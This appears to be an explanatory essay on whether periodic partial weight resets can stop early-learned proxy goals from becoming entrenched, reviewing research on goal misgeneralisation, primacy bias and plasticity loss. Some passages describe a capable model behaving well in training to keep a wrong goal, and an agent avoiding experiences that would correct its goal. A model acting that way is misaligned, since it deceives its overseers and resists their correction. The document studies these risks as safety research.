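# Can periodic partial weight resets keep early-learned goals from becoming entrenched?

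## What is being proposed, and what would it have to prevent?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve the network's outputs. In a partial reset, engineers pause training, either replace some of the weights with new random values or move all of them part of the way back towards random values, and then resume. The technique is common in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Engineers usually use it to help a network that has become bad at learning.

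Periodically resetting part of the weights might also weaken a wrong goal while enough training remains to learn the right one. A system can pick up such a goal early in training because pursuing it happened to earn reward. If the goal becomes entrenched, later training may fail to correct it.

Nobody has shown that periodic partial resets keep early-learned goals from becoming entrenched. Resets do restore learning. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that periodic resets consistently improved agents that had overfitted their earliest experience. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and Da Silva (2025), in *AltNet*, describe resets as a strategy that often raises overall performance but causes a temporary drop. However, no known published experiment takes a network with a wrong goal, resets part of it, retrains it and then measures what it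 pursues. The nearest work, Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), traces how goals from one stage of training carry over into the next, but it involves no resets. Any claim about how resets affect goals is therefore an inference from research on how they affect learning.

### How training produces behaviour

During training, an algorithm scores the network's outputs and calculates the direction in which a small change to each weight would improve the score. Together, these directions are called the gradient. The algorithm then changes all the weights slightly in those directions, which is one gradient update, and repeats the process many times. Each update starts from the weights left by earlier updates, so the order of the training data can matter as well as its content.

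In reinforcement learning the network acts as a policy: it takes in a description of the current situation and assigns a probability to each available action. The environment answers with a new situation and a number, the reward. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. No goal appears in this sum. The designers have an outcome in mind and write a reward that they hope will track it. The updates then make well-rewarded actions more likely, whatever it is inside the network that produces those actions.

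Large language models are first pretrained to predict text, then post-trained to act as assistants or agents. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) reason about future systems using a simple version of this sequence, in which pretraining is followed by reinforcement learning on a reward function learned from human judgements. Brown and Young list more stages for current frontier systems, with pretraining followed by fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Developers design some of these stages specifically to shape a model's values. Each stage starts from the weights of the one before, so "early" can mean the first hours of one reinforcement-learning run or the whole of pretraining.

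### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of a wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to random places that the agent could reach.

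The agent still ran and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. It did not ignore the coin entirely, since it missed it somewhat less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated for an agent that treated the coin as invisible.

In training, going right and going to the wall had been the same thing, so the researchers ran a follow-up test with a permeable end wall to see which the agent had learned. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and went through it every time. The agent also had a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the policy's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The policy and the critic had thus learned different substitutes for the coin, so resetting only one part of the network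 might not erase both.

Reaching the coin is usually called the intended goal, meaning the one the designers want the system to pursue. Going right is a proxy goal, because it earns nearly the same reward in training but does not reliably lead to the coin elsewhere. Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in new situations, after training that rewarded the right behaviour. An agent that gets stuck on an obstacle shows a failure of capability instead, and an agent trained on a faulty reward shows a failure of specification. The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, and the central point of *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is that a correct specification does not guarantee a correct goal.

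A system has a goal, in their sense, if its behaviour in some setting amounts to performing a task well. It doesn't need to represent the goal internally or desire it. This definition is enough for the question about resets, because what matters is whether the agent goes for the coin after retraining.

### When is a proxy goal entrenched?

CoinRun shows an agent learning a proxy goal, but it does not show entrenchment, because no training level gave the agent a reason to stop going right. A proxy goal is entrenched in the strict sense only if the agent keeps it despite later training that contradicts it. If the agent keeps the goal because nothing contradicts it, the remedy is better training data, and erasing weights without supplying that data would probably lead the network to learn the same goal again.

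Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give "contradict" a precise meaning in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a training level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Such a level never gives a training signal against pursuing the proxy goal optimally. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal scores clearly worse than optimal on the intended goal. These levels supply disambiguating data, which are situations where the two goals require different behaviour.

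A little disambiguating data may not be enough to keep training from settling on a proxy goal. Suppose the total reward on each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the levels distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere scores perfectly on the other levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If α is 0.01, training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can therefore stop at this policy.

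The threshold varied a good deal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three small grid worlds, including a maze where a mouse seeks cheese that usually lies in a corner. With standard training, agents in two of the worlds kept pursuing the proxy goal unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1% was enough. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels helped greatly.

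Those failures are only weak evidence of entrenchment, even though the agents pursued a proxy goal that the training data contradicted. The rare levels were in the mix from the first step, so a weak training signal is enough to explain the result, regardless of what the agents learned first. Establishing entrenchment would require training a network without the early history on the same later data and finding that it learns the intended goal.

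Brown and Young come closer, because their agents learned one goal after another. They trained small networks for 3 million steps to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then trained copies for another 3 million steps on a different object. Of their 108 main agents, 96 went through both stages. In the tests, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, over 100 episodes per pair. The agents kept much of their preference for colours and shapes that had appeared only in the first stage. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds.

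This is good evidence that early goals have lasting effects, at least in toy mazes. But Brown and Young's mazes each contained only one object. An agent that still preferred blue lost nothing in a maze whose only object was a cross, so the second stage mostly didn't penalize preferences learned in the first.

Later experience that contradicts an early goal can also remove it without a reset. In Tree Gridworld, an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first the agent chopped so poorly that any improvement increased its reward, so its experience fitted "chop as fast as possible" just as well as "chop sustainably". Once competent, it cleared nearly all the trees and then got almost no reward for a long time. After that it gave up the proxy goal of chopping as fast as possible and learned to leave the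 trees alone when few remained.

A reinforcement-learning agent partly chooses its own training data, which complicates the problem. *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracks an agent that plays the card game *Slay the Spire 2* through real changes to the rules. One change weakened a card that the agent had been taking at three of every four opportunities, and the agent stopped taking it. After the researchers restored the original rule, the agent turned the card down all 156 times it was offered, and it needed 400 to 500 million decisions of further training to recover about half of its former preference. The experiment concerns a choice of cards, not a goal, but the same mechanism could apply to goals, because an agent that never tries an option collects almost no evidence about it. By the strict definition this is not entrenchment, because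 the contrary evidence hardly entered training. A reset might still help by making the agent's choices more random for a while, which would change the data it gathers.

### The procedure and its four conditions

As a procedure, the proposal is short:

1. Train the system as usual and keep the data it has trained on.
2. At a set point, re-initialise part of the weights, for instance the last few layers of the network.
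3. Retrain on data that now include later experience as well as the early experience.
4. Repeat on a schedule, and stop early enough for the network to recover before training ends.

This is close to what Nikishin and colleagues did, though their aim was different. They periodically re-initialised the last layers of their agents' networks but kept the replay buffer, the store of past experience that the agents continued to train on.

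The hoped-for effect on goals depends on changing the order in which weights are trained on the data. At first, the network trains on the early data alone. After a reset, the new weights train on early and late data together. A proxy goal that prevailed only because it came first would lose that advantage, but one that prevailed because it was easier to learn would still be easier to learn and might prevail again.

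In CoinRun, resets could improve on ordinary training only if levels with a moved coin appear late, there are enough of them to teach a fresh network to seek the coin, and the existing network fails to learn from them. If the coin never moves during training, the data doesn't distinguish seeking the coin from going to its usual location, so a reset can't help. If the coin moves in a few per cent of levels from the beginning, ordinary training already largely teaches the network to seek it. It is unknown whether the training runs that matter often meet all three conditions.

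Four conditions have to hold together for the proposal to work.

Early goals must persist. If ordinary training on later data removes them, as it did in Tree Gridworld, resets are unnecessary.

To remove a goal, a reset must change the weights that encode it. Re-initialising the last layers leaves the earlier layers and the features they have learned intact. If a CoinRun network's early layers detected walls clearly but barely detected coins, the wall would still be the obvious thing for new final layers to steer by. This is conjecture, but it follows from the design of the method. The problem is larger in a language model, where a goal might depend on pretrained weights that no one would want to erase.

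Retraining must favour the intended goal, which requires enough data from situations where that goal and the alternatives lead to different behaviour, and a reward that is correct in those situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume such a reward but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in rare cases. Ngo and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a system understands its training and behaves well throughout in order to keep its goal. Its behaviour in training would never differ from what the designers want, so there would be no misbehaviour for the reward to correct.

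Finally, any loss of performance after a reset must be tolerable. In Nikishin and colleagues' simulated control tasks, agents whose performance fell after a reset often recovered within a few thousand steps, largely because they could still learn from the replay buffer. Periodically emptying the buffer seriously harmed performance. Maheshwari and colleagues warn that even a temporary drop can be dangerous when a system is already deployed in the real world.

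## Do neural networks overweight what they learn first?

Resets can only help against entrenched goals if what a network learns early tends to survive later training. Researchers have run few experiments on goals directly, but they have often tested whether early data has lasting effects on a network's estimates, features and abilities, and they have often found that it does. These effects differ in kind, though, and some shrink or vanish after small changes to the training procedure.

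### A hundred data points and a hundred thousand updates

Nikishin and colleagues use the term primacy bias for a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning. A network overfits when it matches the quirks of a particular set of data so closely that it does worse on other data. Agents with a replay buffer are especially prone to this, because an observation from the first minutes can be sampled many times over the run, while a recent one has had few chances. The risk grows with the replay ratio, the number of weight updates per step of new experience, because a high ratio means many updates early on, when the agent has stored little data.

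Nikishin and colleagues tested how severe this effect could get with an extreme setup they call heavy priming. Their agent was rewarded for making a simulated four-legged robot run. It learned with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that normally makes one update per step. The researchers let the agent collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on only those points, and then resumed ordinary training. After almost a million new steps of experience, the agent had still not recovered. The researchers acknowledge that nobody would train a real system this way.

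An agent that performs badly also gathers bad data. For example, a robot that keeps falling over collects data mostly about lying on the ground. The agent's poor performance could therefore come from its data, in which case repairing its network would not help. Nikishin and colleagues tested this with an agent that performed poorly because it made nine updates per step. They gave its replay buffer to a new agent with the same algorithm and settings but freshly initialised weights. The new agent's performance rose quickly and approached the best possible.

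Both agents had the same stored experience and the same method of learning from it, but their networks were in different states. The fresh agent could not have learned so fast if the buffer had lacked the information needed to run well, so the fault must lie in what training had done to the failing agent's network. The comparison isn't perfect, because the fresh agent went on to collect its own experience, which got better as the agent improved. But the old data was clearly good enough to start from.

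It is less clear what had gone wrong in the network. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the priming experiment on a simpler task, in which a simulated finger spins an object. They collected 1,000 data points and primed agents with 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates. During priming, the critic's estimates of future reward grew implausibly large, even for situations in the stored data. Overfitting should have produced accurate estimates on the stored data and poor ones elsewhere. More heavily primed agents took longer to start learning, but most could recover given enough new experience.

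Hussing and colleagues then changed one line of code so that the critic rescaled its internal features to a fixed length before its last layer. With this change the estimates stayed reasonable, and even heavily primed agents began learning immediately. They also found runaway estimates in ordinary training with 32 updates per step, at arbitrary times and not only near the beginning. A bias towards early data would not easily explain this. Resets still helped agents with the corrected critic somewhat, so runaway estimates are probably not the only problem.

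This makes the priming experiment much weaker evidence about goals. Its agent failed at its task because its critic was broken, whereas an agent with a proxy goal is competent. The experiment shows that early training can leave a network in a bad state that later data repairs slowly or not at all, but the agent was not holding on to a goal it had learned.

### Features good enough to keep

Image classification gives cleaner evidence, because a classifier's outputs do not affect what data it trains on. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, for 2,500 epochs, or passes through the data. For the first 1,000 epochs, they altered the training data in one of three ways and reduced the alteration step by step to zero. They used the full,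 correct data for the last 1,500.

| Training data during the first 1,000 epochs | Final error on training images | Final error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Random labels, redrawn every epoch and gradually corrected | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Fixed wrong labels, gradually corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small part of the data, gradually growing to all of it | 0.18% | 23.4% |

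The four kinds of network performed almost identically on the training images. On new images, the networks that had started with a small part of the data made over one and a half times as many mistakes as those with a clean history, even though their labels had always been correct. Accuracy on new images had levelled off well before the end, so more of the same clean training would probably not have closed the gap.

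Igl and colleagues then trained fresh networks to copy the damaged networks' answers on the training images, without using the true labels. The copies did as well on new images as undamaged networks. The problem therefore lay in the damaged networks' internal features, not in their answers on the training images. Igl and colleagues based their reinforcement-learning method, ITER, on this result.

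One hypothesis is that networks hold on to legacy features, which are aspects of the input they learned to detect in earlier data. When the data changes, a network can build new features or reuse the ones it has, and reuse is easier. If the old features already separate most of the training images, little error remains to drive the learning of better ones. If this is right, early features should do the most lasting harm when they are fairly useful, since the network would replace useless ones and ideal ones would do no damage.

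To test this, Igl and colleagues simplified training to two phases:

1. Leave a fraction f of the training data intact and corrupt or remove the rest. Train a network on the result for 700 epochs.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, train a new last layer on the correct data, and measure accuracy on new images. This shows how useful the early features are for the real task.
3. Take the network from step 1 and train all of it on the correct data for another 800 epochs.
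4. Freeze it again, train another new last layer and measure accuracy on new images. This shows how well the network has recovered.
5. Repeat with values of f from nearly 0 up to 1.

Early features that supported an accuracy of only about 30% hardly affected the final result, but those that supported about 60% made it markedly worse. The harm disappeared as the early features approached the quality of those learned from correct data. Networks whose early features fell in the harmful middle range also came to rely on more features, as one would expect if they were combining many narrow ones.

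This pattern also counts against the popular rival explanation that early training does its damage mainly by making the network rigid, for example by killing neurons. A dead neuron outputs zero for every input and therefore stops learning. If this explanation were right, the networks that began with almost entirely corrupted data should have done badly too, but they recovered well.

A proxy goal resembles the harmful middle case. In CoinRun, going right earns full reward on every ordinary level. If training later included a few levels with the coin elsewhere, going right would still work on most levels, so it would be relevant but suboptimal, like the features that supported 60% accuracy. If an early goal earned almost nothing, training would soon replace it with a better one.

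Igl and colleagues measured image features and classification accuracy, so their results apply to goals only by analogy. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on goals. Their networks ended with about 0.2% error on the training images, which left training almost nothing to correct. A proxy goal that fails on a tenth of training levels still loses reward, so training continues to act against it. The analogy therefore fits best when few training examples distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. In that case, however, ordinary training may fail to correct the proxy whether or not it was learned first.

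### How permanent is the damage?

Whether the effect is permanent, as Igl and colleagues say, may depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on heavily pixelated pictures and then on clean ones for 160 epochs. The longer the pixelated phase lasted, the less accurate the final network tended to be. The loss of accuracy was larger when training began with just 1,000 clean pictures instead of pixelated ones.

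In these runs the learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% every epoch. After 100 epochs it was below a twentieth of its starting value, so a network switched to clean data at that point could no longer change much. When Pawlak raised the rate back to 0.1 at the switch, all of the damage from starting with 1,000 pictures disappeared, as did most of the damage from pixelated pictures. The training schedule had therefore caused a good part of what looked like lasting damage.

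That cannot fully explain the earlier result, because Igl and colleagues kept their learning rate constant. The rate was very low, at 0.0003, so a higher one might also have helped their networks, but their experiments don't settle this.

Pawlak's results were less reassuring when only some of the ten categories were pixelated early on. Mistakes clustered around those categories, and the network often assigned pictures from the other categories to them, though overall accuracy could stay high. Pawlak concludes that such narrow damage is harder to detect and responds less to a raised learning rate. Speculatively, a proxy goal might be similarly narrow, affecting behaviour in a few situations while barely changing average reward.

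### Early or just easy?

CoinRun agents probably learn to go right early because it is easy to learn. This makes it hard to tell whether going right has an advantage because it is learned early or because it is easy. The difference matters because a reset can remove only the advantage of being learned early.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found a way to separate the two. They trained small networks to report two features of strings of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one particular digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The features were statistically independent, and the networks learned to report both perfectly.

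Even so, the easy feature dominated the layer just before the output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it accounted for over 50% of the variation in that layer's activity, against about 5% for the hard feature. Networks normally learn the easy feature first, so either its simplicity or its early start could be responsible. To separate the two, some networks in the 2024 experiments learned the hard feature completely before training on the easy one began. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more of the variation, which suggests that learning order and simplicity each have an effect.

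How much of the gap comes from learning order and how much from difficulty depends on the measurement. A network can compute a hard feature in several ways that leave different patterns of activity. When Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern related to the four relevant inputs, the gap vanished in networks that had learned the hard feature first but remained large in those that had learned both features together. On that measure, order looks much more important. But in one common type of image network, the shape of objects dominated the internal activity even though the network had learned their colour first.

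Strongly represented features can also influence what a network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues fed the activity of their trained networks into new classifiers, which had to predict a label that the easy and hard features indicated equally well. When both features were highly reliable, the classifiers relied heavily on the easy one. This is close to the choice between a proxy goal and an intended goal when training rewards both equally. It also lends some support to the worry that resetting only the last layers would leave a proxy goal's advantage in place.

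### Does order matter in language models?

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) found no sign that early learning resists replacement in language models. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, they tested whether models share the human difficulty with learning a second language late. They trained some models from scratch on one language and then another, such as German followed by English, with six passes through each dataset. They trained other models on both languages from the start.

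The models learned the late language as well as, or better than, models that had seen both languages from the beginning, and they forgot the early one. People tend to learn a late language less well and retain the early one. The models showed this human-like pattern only when the researchers added a penalty that made the weights harder to change after the first language, which suggests that being learned first is not enough for something to be retained.

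Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, reach a different conclusion with a measure they call primacy sensitivity. They train two copies of a model. One starts with the target data, meaning the data on which they will judge it, and the other starts with different data. Both then go through the same second phase, which consists mostly of target data. For a model with N weights, primacy sensitivity is

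Δ(N) = lim (t → ∞) [ ℓ(θ_other(t)) − ℓ(θ_target(t)) ]

Here θ_other(t) and θ_target(t) are the weights of the two copies after t training steps, and ℓ is the error on the target data. The subscript shows which data each copy saw first. A positive value means that starting with other data left the model worse at the target even after very long training. In practice, Harwani and Zheng stop training when performance on the target has levelled off.

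The first experiment used small image classifiers of varying width. One copy of each network trained on randomly labelled images for its first 30,000 updates, while the other trained on correctly labelled images. Over the next 120,000 updates, both copies saw correct labels three quarters of the time and a new set of random labels the rest of the time. The random start did clear and lasting harm in narrow networks, but the harm fell sharply as width increased and was close to zero in the widest networks.

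Harwani and Zheng attribute this to spare capacity. They compared the units that were most active at the end of each phase. Narrow networks used many of the same units for the correct labels as they had for the random ones. Wide networks had enough spare units to learn the correct labels largely with different ones. This evidence is correlational, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

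By the end of training, the networks performed poorly on the random labels they had learned first, even the narrow networks whose later learning had suffered most. Learning those labels had lastingly harmed later learning, but the early behaviour itself did not survive, as it would have to for a goal to be entrenched.

Harwani and Zheng trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights, using English as the target. During the first half of training, a model saw either English or one of four alternatives: code, mathematics, German or Finnish. During the second half, three out of every four updates used English and the fourth used the alternative. At all three sizes, models that had not started with English ended up clearly worse at it. The researchers attribute the effect's persistence in larger models to the larger amount of training data, which left those models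 little spare capacity. On this view, extra weights protect a network only if they increase its capacity relative to its data.

The language-model result is weaker than it looks because the models saw different amounts of English. English made up 87.5% of updates for the English-first models and 37.5% for the others. At 1 billion weights, that is about 1.2 billion bytes of English text versus 0.5 billion. Harwani and Zheng say that each phase was largely long enough for performance to level off, but half a billion bytes is very little for a model of that size, and more English would probably have helped whenever it came. Their explanation also fits the numbers poorly, because the largest model had ten times as many weights as the smallest but less than five times as many updates, giving it the most capacity relative to its data. It would be much more informative to compare models that saw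 the same amount of English in a different order.

The two language experiments may disagree because only one kept supplying early-type data. Harwani and Zheng included it in the second phase because models of this size can otherwise forget what they learned first. The models that Constantinescu and colleagues trained on one language after the other did forget their first language. Early learning in language models may last mainly when later data keeps supporting it. Later data usually does support a proxy goal, because training keeps rewarding that goal in every situation that doesn't distinguish it from the intended one.

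### Do language models become worse at learning?

Long training might also make a model slower to learn anything new, regardless of what it learned first. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested this by training models on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per language. The models went through this cycle up to 48 times.

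At the end of each cycle, the researchers copied the model and trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, a language that was not in the cycle and is not closely related to any in it. They measured the copy's error on other Vietnamese text every 95 steps, plotted it as a curve and calculated the area under the curve, or AUC. A model that learns quickly brings its error down early and has a small AUC. The researchers then discarded the copy, so the main model never learned any Vietnamese. They expressed the result after cycle k as a percentage change from the first cycle:

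change = 100 × (AUC_k / AUC_1 − 1)

The models had from 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that converts tokens into numbers. In every model, the AUC eventually began to rise, which means the model was losing plasticity. In the two smallest, this began right after the first cycle. Larger models first got better at learning Vietnamese, because knowledge of other languages helped, and only later got worse. The model with 83 million parameters kept improving until the seventh cycle.

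The changes were small. At its best, the 314-million-parameter model's AUC was just over 1.5% below its first value, and the 53-million-parameter model had improved by 0.5%. When the researchers probed more often, differences in how much each language helped with Vietnamese often hid the loss of plasticity. To find out when the loss began, they had to restrict the extra probes to languages that helped about equally and smooth the results.

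They then fitted a formula for the onset:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

P is the number of parameters, and T is the number of 5-billion-token turns before plasticity starts to fall. Making a model ten times as large multiplies T by about 6.7. The formula gives 360 turns, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for 1 billion parameters and about 9 trillion tokens for 7 billion parameters.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that this roughly agrees with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025), which found that models with 1 billion parameters did worse after fine-tuning if they had been pretrained on more than 2 trillion tokens. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no consistent decline at 2 trillion. The causes may differ, though. Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to longer pretraining making the weights more sensitive, so that later updates do more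 harm. This would make a model easier to disrupt, whereas entrenchment would make what it has learned harder to change.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest models, with 5, 12 and 27 million parameters, on all eight languages mixed together. These models lost plasticity too, so networks can lose plasticity without sudden changes in the data and without any one kind of data coming first. The researchers looked for a cause inside the networks and found some large changes. In one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, for example, more than 95% of the units had become nearly inactive. But no measurement they tried matched the decline across all the models.

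### Three effects that are easy to confuse

Researchers often discuss plasticity loss, legacy features and overfitting to early data together, and sometimes call all three "primacy bias". This section separates them because they have different implications for goals.

Plasticity loss makes a network slower to learn new things in general. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a declining ability to reduce the error on training data. If plasticity loss kept a proxy goal in place, the same network should also struggle with unrelated tasks, such as learning Vietnamese. But a slowdown of about one per cent does not seem large enough to keep a goal in place when training clearly contradicts it.

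A network with legacy features learns its training data well but does worse on new data. Lyle and colleagues attribute this to unsuitable features that the network learns in the first phase and fails to replace. They found that temporarily raising the effective learning rate, which is the size of the updates relative to the size of the weights, improved performance on new data in both image classification and reinforcement learning. Of the three effects, this one is the easiest to miss, since nothing looks wrong during training, and the closest to a proxy goal that survives because it works nearly all the time.

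A network that has overfit to early data fails to use later evidence that a fresh network could use. Training a fresh network on the original agent's replay buffer tests for this failure, and showing that a proxy goal is entrenched would take a similar comparison. However, Hussing and colleagues found runaway value estimates, so an apparent case of overfitting may be a numerical fault with a simple fix.

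It is not known whether any of these effects is large in frontier models. The biggest models in the experiments above have 7 billion parameters, and the onset formula was fitted to models with at most 314 million. The formula predicts that a model with 100 billion parameters would start losing plasticity at about 80 trillion tokens, but such a model is more than 300 times larger than any used to fit it. The evidence on size is also mixed, since extra width protected small image classifiers while the language models showed no such clear benefit. All of these experiments measured reward, error, accuracy or internal activity, and none tested whether a large model still pursues a goal it learned early on.

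## By what routes could an early proxy goal become entrenched?

An early proxy goal could survive later training for several reasons. Later training may contain too little evidence against the goal, or build on features that already support it. The agent may avoid the experiences that would correct it. A capable model may even behave well during training to keep its goal. Small experiments support the first three to different degrees, while the last is more speculative and more disputed.

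### Too little evidence against the proxy

Suppose an agent earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the proxy goal and the intended goal require the same behaviour in 99 of every 100 episodes. Then at most one episode in 100 provides a training signal against pursuing the proxy.

Even that episode may change the agent little. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms adjust behaviour according to how much better or worse an episode went than the critic predicted. If the agent earns a reward of 1 in 99 episodes and 0 in one, and the critic always predicts the average of 0.99, then 99 episodes go 0.01 better than predicted and one goes 0.99 worse. These cancel out, so a weight that affects behaviour in the same way in all 100 episodes gets no net change. Only weights that respond to whatever is unusual about the failed episode, such as those that detect a coin away from the wall, get a net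 change.

More varied training data can quickly raise the share of episodes that distinguish the two goals. Suppose the goals diverge in 1% of the original episodes and in half of the more varied ones. If developers replace 10% of the original episodes with varied ones, the share rises to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%.

| Episodes replaced | Share that distinguishes the goals | Chance that a batch of 100 contains no such episode |
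|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 10.8% | 0.001% |

Replacing a fifth of the data would raise the share above the roughly 10% that agents needed in two of the three grid worlds Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied.

Developers may not know which levels distinguish the goals, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that search for such levels automatically. These methods estimate the agent's regret, the gap between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets, and train the agent more often on levels where regret is high. For example, a mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is somewhere else. In that maze, all of these methods produced agents that sought the cheese when only 1% of the original levels distinguished the goals. One method that could also edit levels worked even when none of the original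 levels did, as long as its edits could move the cheese. But in a harder game with keys and chests, a version that estimated regret badly did worse than standard training.

Sometimes a weak signal can correct a proxy goal if training continues for longer. In another maze, the cheese usually lay on a dish, so going to the dish was a proxy for reaching the cheese. When the cheese and dish were apart in 0.1% of levels, agents with standard training gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. With fewer such levels, 1.5 billion steps of standard training did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

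The proxy had another advantage in this maze, because the agent's input contained six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. When the researchers supplied one copy of each, standard training became fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. A reset would not have removed this advantage, since the new weights would have received the same input.

If no training situation distinguishes the proxy goal from the intended one, more training of the same kind may not help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a version of this for two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training situation. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal everywhere also behaves optimally in training, so a method that guarantees only that the agent is capable and behaves optimally in training can produce it. The proof does not show how likely this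 outcome is.

### Building on features that already work

Early learning can also weaken the signal for learning anything else. Classifiers usually train on a measure of error called cross-entropy, under which each example pushes on the network's output with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the push falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Once a network has learned one reliable cue, most examples push only weakly, including those that could have taught it a second cue.

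*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with a network that sorts points on a plane into two classes. With one arrangement of the points, the network learned to use both horizontal and vertical position. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, a network trained on them used only horizontal position. This may help explain why the image classifiers of Igl and colleagues kept their legacy features.

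Brown and Young found a similar effect on what agents pursue. They trained an agent on one red object and then on a red cross. It came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. In some runs, the agent's reward did not drop when the second stage began, because the new object had a feature the agent already sought. The agent therefore had little reason to learn about the rest of the object.

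Their mathematical model shows how this could happen. In a simplified version, an object's value to the agent is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Training on an object raises both equally until their sum reaches a target, and then stops. If all values start at 0 and the target is 1, the results are:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
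| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When the agent moves from red diamonds to red crosses, red already contributes 0.5, so red and the cross shape split the remaining 0.5 and each gain 0.25. The agent therefore finishes training on crosses still valuing the diamond shape twice as much as the cross shape. If the two objects had no feature in common, their order would not matter in this version. Brown and Young likewise saw no strong order effect in such cases.

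In the full model, adding an unrewarded object to the maze lowers the values of that object's features. If the model is right, training on red crosses with red diamonds as decoys should therefore wear away the old preference for diamonds. The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others.

### Avoiding the evidence

A reinforcement-learning agent's proxy goal can also keep it from encountering contrary evidence. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' card-playing agent stopped taking a card, so it learned little about the card's restored value.

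The simplest case is a learner that estimates the reward for each action, starts every estimate at 0 and always takes the action with the highest estimate. If the first action it tries gives a reward of 1, it will repeat that action forever, even if another would give 10.

Most agents explore more than this, but scarce evidence and narrow behaviour can compound each other. Suppose the coin is away from the wall in one episode in 100, and the agent goes for the coin in one in 100 of those. The agent is then rewarded for reaching a displaced coin in only one episode in 10,000. When it fails in the other displaced-coin episodes, it gets evidence that going to the wall does not work there, but not of what would.

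In shard theory, this kind of feedback is central to how values form. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed the theory to explain human values. A shard is an influence on decisions, built up by past rewards, that becomes active in particular contexts. For example, if a friend's smile is rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time, these thoughts grow into a more general influence on how the person behaves around friends.

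Supporters apply the same reasoning to artificial agents. An agent that earns reward by seeking apples will seek more apples, and the resulting rewards will strengthen the habit. A more capable agent might also foresee how an experience would change it. Many people avoid heroin because they foresee how it would change them, even though they expect it to be intensely rewarding. On this view, an early proxy goal could last both because it keeps earning reward and because the agent avoids experiences that would weaken it.

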